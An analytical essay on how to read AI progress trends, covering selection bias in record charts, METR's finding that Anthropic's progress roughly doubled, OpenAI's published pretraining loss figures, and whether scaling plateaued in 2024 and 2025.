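The standard error covers only random scatter. It doesn't account for biases in how models end up on the chart, and more data won't remove those biases.

Outsiders mostly see the models that companies choose to release. Shelving a weak model hides a bad run, and holding back a strong one hides progress. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that an unreleased Anthropic model mentioned in December 2026 had an AECI of 186.3, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 179.4. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, the gap is nearly three months of progress. If companies held back their best models for longer, the public trend would flatten even if research continued at the same speed.

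Many charts show only models that set a record when they came out. Such a series can never fall, and its scores are too high on average because lucky models are more likely to set records. With noise of 3 points, the best of two equally able models scores about 1.7 points above its true ability on average, and the best of five about 3.5 points above. If the number of serious competitors rose from two to five in a year, the record would rise by 1.8 points without real progress. A lucky record can also create a false plateau, since the next few models may be better and still fail to beat it.

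To check for this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. It also converted the record series to daily values, so that a burst of releases would not count as faster progress. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

Release dates come some time after training, and the delay can vary. A constant delay shifts the trend line later without changing its slope. But if a company trains four models over a year with a total gain of 15 points, and the delay grows from two months to six, the releases span sixteen months and the trend appears to be about 11 points a year. If the delay shrinks from six months to two, the releases span eight months and the trend appears to be 22.5 points a year.

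Time is also a poor proxy for compute. A bend in a chart plotted by date may just mean that a company paused its scaling and then caught up, as gw suggests OpenAI did, so the bend is only a reason to check the compute records.

### One industry trend, two companies

An industry trend can bend even if no company's growth rate changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

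Capability records differ a little because the chart follows whichever company is ahead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that the industry's ECI trend merges two separate speed-ups. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, which put OpenAI in the lead and made its trend the industry's. Anthropic's models also roughly doubled their rate of improvement in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Each company sped up once, so the industry is not moving at four times its original pace.

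On Epoch AI's scale, OpenAI's best score rose by 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by 23 points in the 16 months to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rose by 15 points in the 15 months from Claude 2 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 16 points in the 13 months to Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who followed only OpenAI in the summer of 2024 would have seen something close to a plateau, even though Anthropic's models were improving steadily. The exact gains are uncertain, since the interval around GPT-4's score alone is 18 points wide.

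Splitting the data by company makes each slope less certain, because each series is shorter than the combined one, and nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's data as sparse and noisy. The argument is convincing that an industry-wide bend need not have an industry-wide cause, but less convincing about how much each company sped up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff from August to October 2026 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR concluded that progress has roughly doubled since October 2025, but this estimate applies to well-specified tasks and depends on how one draws the trend lines. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's own range for this estimate. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's AECI chart under other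 assumptions (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

| Way of fitting the trend | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | about 1.9 |
| METR's estimates with the benchmarks analysed in different ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos, followed by a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay's steeper slope from ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

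Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, so the jump could be a one-off gain from size, without any lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation, with a step at Mythos and the same slope before and after. The unreleased models count against it because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. But dprkay notes that a jump combined with a steeper slope also fits the data quite well.

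Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within two points of them. dprkay thinks they are probably checkpoints of the same pretrained models. If so, they add less information than two new models would, because the standard-error formula assumes that each score varies independently. dprkay also accepts that the whole bend may be noise that happens to match expectations, but thinks it more likely that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice that pace.

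If nostalgebraist's account is right, adding other companies' models should lower the figure, as it does. OpenAI had already sped up by 2025, so including its models makes the old trend steeper and any later bend smaller.

The cause is harder to establish than the bend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Nostalgebraist asks why the bend isn't simply Anthropic getting the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The two explanations partly overlap, since Lorica reports that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the bend began. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from judging the rest, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

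### The same test for a slowdown

If METR had found a slowdown as large as the acceleration it reported, it would have estimated that Anthropic's progress had fallen to about half its old pace. The estimate would range from 0.34 to 0.91 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and would be 0.71 with other companies' models included. Few people would accept this as proof that scaling had stopped working. Most would ask about the break date, the unreleased models and the training compute, and they should ask the same questions about an acceleration.

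According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy defines a dramatic acceleration in advance as progress that is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. The published AECI trend can't establish this by itself, because the estimated speedup of 1.9 is slightly below 2 and its interval extends from about 1.3 to 3.

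A matching definition of a slowdown would require progress at half the slowest sustained rate of the past, with slower growth in compute ruled out as the cause. OpenAI's four releases in late 2025 don't clearly meet the first condition. They improved at a third of the usual pace, but the 95% interval for their slope runs from about −18 to 27 points a year, which includes both a decline and nearly twice the old trend.

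## Was there a plateau in 2024 and 2025?

Reports that scaling had stalled began in November 2024, and for two years outsiders had little besides test scores to check them against. Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 now give a partial answer. The losses of OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, hardly fell between 2023 and late 2025. But capability scores rose faster in those years than before, Anthropic's losses kept falling, and OpenAI's dropped steeply in 2026. So OpenAI's losses did plateau for a time, and the dispute is now mostly about why.

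### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Employees who had tried Orion found it better at language tasks but not reliably better at coding. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved less than its size and cost seemed to justify. Both articles relied on anonymous sources, and both mentioned a shortage of good new training text.

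Neither article reported the models' loss or the loss that scaling laws had predicted, so outsiders could not tell whether the models had done worse than predicted or had matched the prediction and still disappointed the staff.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the reports as confirmation that large language models had reached diminishing returns. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He explained at a conference in December that while computing power was still growing, "we have but one internet". His claim was narrower than Marcus's, since he expected progress to continue by other methods.

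Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the reports with "there is no wall". The gains of o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September, came from reinforcement learning. Defenders of scaling could therefore cite o1 as evidence of continued progress, but not as evidence against Sutskever's claim about pretraining.

Claude 3.5 Opus is poor evidence for either side, because Anthropic never released it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that the model had trained well and that Anthropic had kept it for internal use, including to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a month later that no larger model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

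### GPT-4.5 and what people compared it with

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and 15 times as much for output. These are some of the scores in OpenAI's launch announcement:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
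| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

o3-mini was a small, cheap reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier. Next to it, GPT-4.5 looked like an expensive failure, and many people drew that conclusion. But like the comparison with o3, this one mostly measures the value of reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 is better compared with GPT-4o, because neither had large-scale training in reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 18 points higher in science and 27 higher in mathematics, but only 7 higher on software repairs. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, wrote that everything was a little better but in ways that were hard to point to. He also said that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute, which made the small improvement sound disappointing.

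According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI's team judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on held-out internal code, because many public test questions had leaked into training data. Outsiders could not see that loss until November 2026.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits to the pace of progress. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The table combines losses summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the losses and AECI scores from Anthropic's reply, as tabulated by oaoage. The third column is e^−loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens.

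| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| A later model with major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 46.8% | – |

From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by about 0.008 in 25 months. Don't Worry About the Vase says pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and that the new improvement began with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 was a huge leap beyond that.

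The flat stretch probably contains fewer separate training runs than models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, as one would expect if OpenAI built all three on the same base model or close relatives of it. In that case, their similar losses show that OpenAI kept using a base model, not that it trained bigger ones without improvement.

Capability scores changed a lot across the same models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

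Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the series. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, which has an even lower loss, so the steep slope does not depend on it.

The ratio of 7.1 between the slopes is less certain than the bend. The first line falls by only 0.022 a year, and much of that comes from the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Starting the series at GPT-4 would make the first slope smaller and the ratio much larger. According to Techkoll, METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The difference between the slopes, about 0.13 a year, describes the change better because it does not involve dividing by a number close to zero.

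### Anthropic's losses kept falling

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measured loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

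Anthropic's curve is the best evidence against an industry-wide plateau in pretraining. If larger runs or better methods had stopped reducing loss for everyone in 2024, that curve should have flattened too. A flat stretch at one company points to a cause within that company, such as its training runs or where it chose to spend compute.

The argument has a gap, because Anthropic's chart also has dates on the horizontal axis. The loss could have kept falling because Anthropic's researchers found better data and methods, even if each tenfold increase in compute helped less than before. This is plausible, since Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

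Open models also improved in pretraining during this period. In Ivanov's study of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the best models gained 13.3 ECI points a year. About 6.4 of those points were associated with lower base-model loss, and the rest did not depend on it. This suggests that pretraining still played a large role when it had supposedly stalled. However, open developers were behind the leading companies and may have been making gains that the leaders had already made.

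### Is the 2026 drop an artefact?

OpenAI's chart has several weaknesses, and some of them affect the flat stretch more than the drop. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the chart's whole shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small.

A small test set is a bigger problem for the absolute losses than for the changes between models. All 13 models were tested on the same text, so unusually difficult code would raise every model's loss and leave the differences mostly unchanged. A false drop of 0.14 would require text that only the newest models predict unusually well, as they would if copies of it had leaked into their training data.

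OpenAI also changed tokenizers, from cl100k to o200k, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The change came too early to explain the 2026 drop, but it could have hidden an earlier improvement. If o200k splits OpenAI's code into 2% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss per o200k token would be 0.929 instead of 0.91, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.025 instead of 0.006. OpenAI could easily settle this by converting every loss to bits per byte.

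Ord also objects that the test is made of code. Recent models have trained on more code, so the test may exaggerate how much their pretraining has improved in general. The effect could be large, because Roberts and colleagues' two models were equal on web pages but differed on programming text by much more than OpenAI's models did between 2023 and 2026. Even Raschka, who takes the chart as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to put in the training mix.

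Ivanov concludes that Ord's point about code does not matter much, and offers some evidence. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed depending on which one he used.

That is reassuring about open models, but it doesn't settle the question for OpenAI's. The correlation across 19 models from several developers could be strong even if one company moved heavily towards code in one year. OpenAI could test the objection directly by publishing the same curve for recent prose.

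The drop is probably real, though it may be smaller on other kinds of text. Anthropic's curve shows a weaker version of it on different code. Later OpenAI models have also done things that earlier ones could not. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

### Why capability scores show no matching bend

If base models suddenly improved much faster in February 2026, one might expect combined capability scores to have sped up too. According to Techkoll, METR finds no such speed-up in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

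They think models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how well the finished model uses additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem in steps. Loss measures only the first. The ECI and MCI let models write long answers, so scores on them depend on both.

A hypothetical example shows how this could remove the bend. Suppose that before 2026 better prediction added 2 points a year to OpenAI's scores and better use of output added 12. If those contributions then changed to 9 and 5 points, loss would fall several times faster, but the capability score would still rise by 14 points a year.

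The table of OpenAI models supports the first half of this explanation, since o1 and o3 improved greatly with almost no change in loss. The second half is harder to accept without more evidence, because it requires gains from using output tokens to have slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up, with the two changes roughly cancelling out. A company might cause this by moving staff and compute from one to the other, but METR presents it only as a hypothesis.

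There are two simpler possibilities. A real bend is easy to miss in a short series of scores. The drop in loss could also be partly specific to code, as Ord suspects, in which case we wouldn't expect general capability to bend so sharply.

The capability scores give much clearer evidence about 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI, the broadest available measure, began rising 90% faster in April of that year, seven months before the start of the most widely reported slowdown in AI. For people who judge AI by finished models, this rules out a general plateau.

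Since September 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen by 14 points a year, but models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If 14 points is about 90% faster than the old pace, the old pace was roughly 7, so models without reasoning training kept improving at close to the old rate. They might have improved faster if developers had not been putting their best work into reasoning models.

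### Did GPT-4.5 fall short of the scaling law?

GPT-4.5 is the only model from the period of flat results that OpenAI presented as a large increase in pretraining, so it is the best test of whether the scaling law failed. OpenAI knows what loss its smaller training runs predicted for GPT-4.5, but it has not published that forecast or the compute used, so outsiders can only make rough estimates.

The table below assumes Karpathy's tenfold increase is correct and uses the exponent from the 2022 formula. The irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table shows results for three values. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so the irreducible loss should be lower than that.

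| Assumed floor | Expected gain from ten times GPT-4's compute | Compute increase that would explain GPT-4.5's gain of 0.034 | Compute increase that would explain the later fall from 0.904 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.122 | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.60 | 0.092 | 2.1 times | 65 times |
| 0.65 | 0.077 | 2.5 times | 230 times |

On these figures, GPT-4.5 achieved less than half of the expected improvement. Seed noise can't explain the shortfall, which is at least 0.043, because the noise measured in small models is below 0.01. This calculation is stronger evidence that pretraining stalled in 2024 than the press reports are.

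It is still far from proof. With the floor at 0.60 and a tokenizer that uses 2% fewer tokens, GPT-4.5's gain would correspond to 3.1 times the compute instead of 2.1. Using the exponent of 0.120 that fits GPT-4's published curve would raise that to 4.3. The rest of the gap could be because compute increased less than tenfold, or because the training mixture helped more with ordinary prose than with code.

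OpenAI's team saw the result differently. In the recorded conversation about the run, a team member said they had aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, measured in effective compute, which counts better methods as additional computation, and felt they had achieved it. If the team was right, the loss was roughly what it had forecast, and the arithmetic above uses the wrong exponent or the wrong floor. Without the forecast, we can't tell which is wrong.

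Combined test scores leave the same uncertainty. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 units higher than GPT-4, slightly more than the 0.39 they estimate for ten times the compute alone. But OpenAI also had two years to improve its methods, which should have added to the gain from compute.

### Bad runs, data and a pause in scaling

GPT-4.5's training had problems, including the summation bug in PyTorch, but it was not a failed run in the usual sense. Its loss was the lowest of any OpenAI model up to GPT-5.2. These problems could explain why the gain was smaller than expected, though nobody has shown that they made the finished model worse.

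There may have been worse runs that outsiders never saw. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for its next flagship model and had run into new problems each time. OpenAI has not published losses for any abandoned run. Abandoned runs would leave the same gap in the record that the chart shows.

Saturated tests are the weakest explanation. They may have added to the sense that progress had slowed, since the leading models all scored near the top of older exams. But o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5 on all three tests in the launch table, so GPT-4.5 had room to do better on them. Saturation also cannot explain OpenAI's flat loss curve, because later models reached much lower losses on the same text.

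A shortage of data is a better explanation. Sutskever and the November reports all blamed a lack of text, and a member of the GPT-4.5 team said that data had begun to limit the model more than compute did in some respects. A shortage would have reduced the gains from larger runs even if the scaling law still held. It evidently was not permanent, since OpenAI found a way to lower the loss by 2026, whether through new text, better use of the old text or more code.

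Most of the evidence fits the explanation that OpenAI did not scale up the pretraining of its main models very much. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that even GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning had just raised capability by 22 points with almost no change in loss, so a company with limited chips had good reason to use them for that.

gw offers a detailed version of this account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's chart. gw suggests that OpenAI first solved its pretraining problems, then applied two years of ordinary research progress, and then scaled up quickly with computing capacity it had already accumulated. Outside estimates put a company's largest runs at three to four months, which would fit into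 the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

The arithmetic is plausible. With a floor of 0.60, the later fall in loss corresponds to about 65 times the compute. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that better methods are worth about a sixfold increase in compute each year, or roughly 35-fold over two years. Actual compute would then need to have about doubled to account for the rest. With a floor of 0.65, it would need to have grown about sevenfold. Both figures are very rough, because Ho and colleagues' estimate is uncertain and includes improvements in post-training.

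When gw says that OpenAI "failed to scale up pretraining", that could mean the company chose to spend its compute elsewhere, or that it tried large runs and they went wrong. The reference to solving pretraining issues suggests that failed runs were at least part of the reason. In that case, bad runs helped cause the pause in scaling, and the two explanations are compatible.

### What the sceptics got right

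Sutskever's narrow claim describes OpenAI's main models well. As Don't Worry About the Vase accepts, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. People who insisted at the time that nothing had changed were wrong about where the gains were coming from. If reinforcement learning on reasoning had not worked, OpenAI's finished models might well have seemed to stop improving for two years.

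The evidence contradicts the broader claim that large language models as a whole had run out of room to improve. Capability scores began rising faster, and pretraining loss later fell faster than at any other time in OpenAI's published series.

Sceptics can still reasonably argue that returns to compute may have weakened. No company has published a chart of loss against training compute for its recent large models. Because better data and new methods coincided with larger runs, it is unclear how much the larger runs contributed to the improvement. If returns to compute did weaken around GPT-4.5, nothing published since shows that they have recovered.

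Their argument about usefulness is also unresolved. The gains since 2024 have been largest in work that software can check, so someone who works mainly on open-ended problems could have seen much less progress than the ECI suggests.
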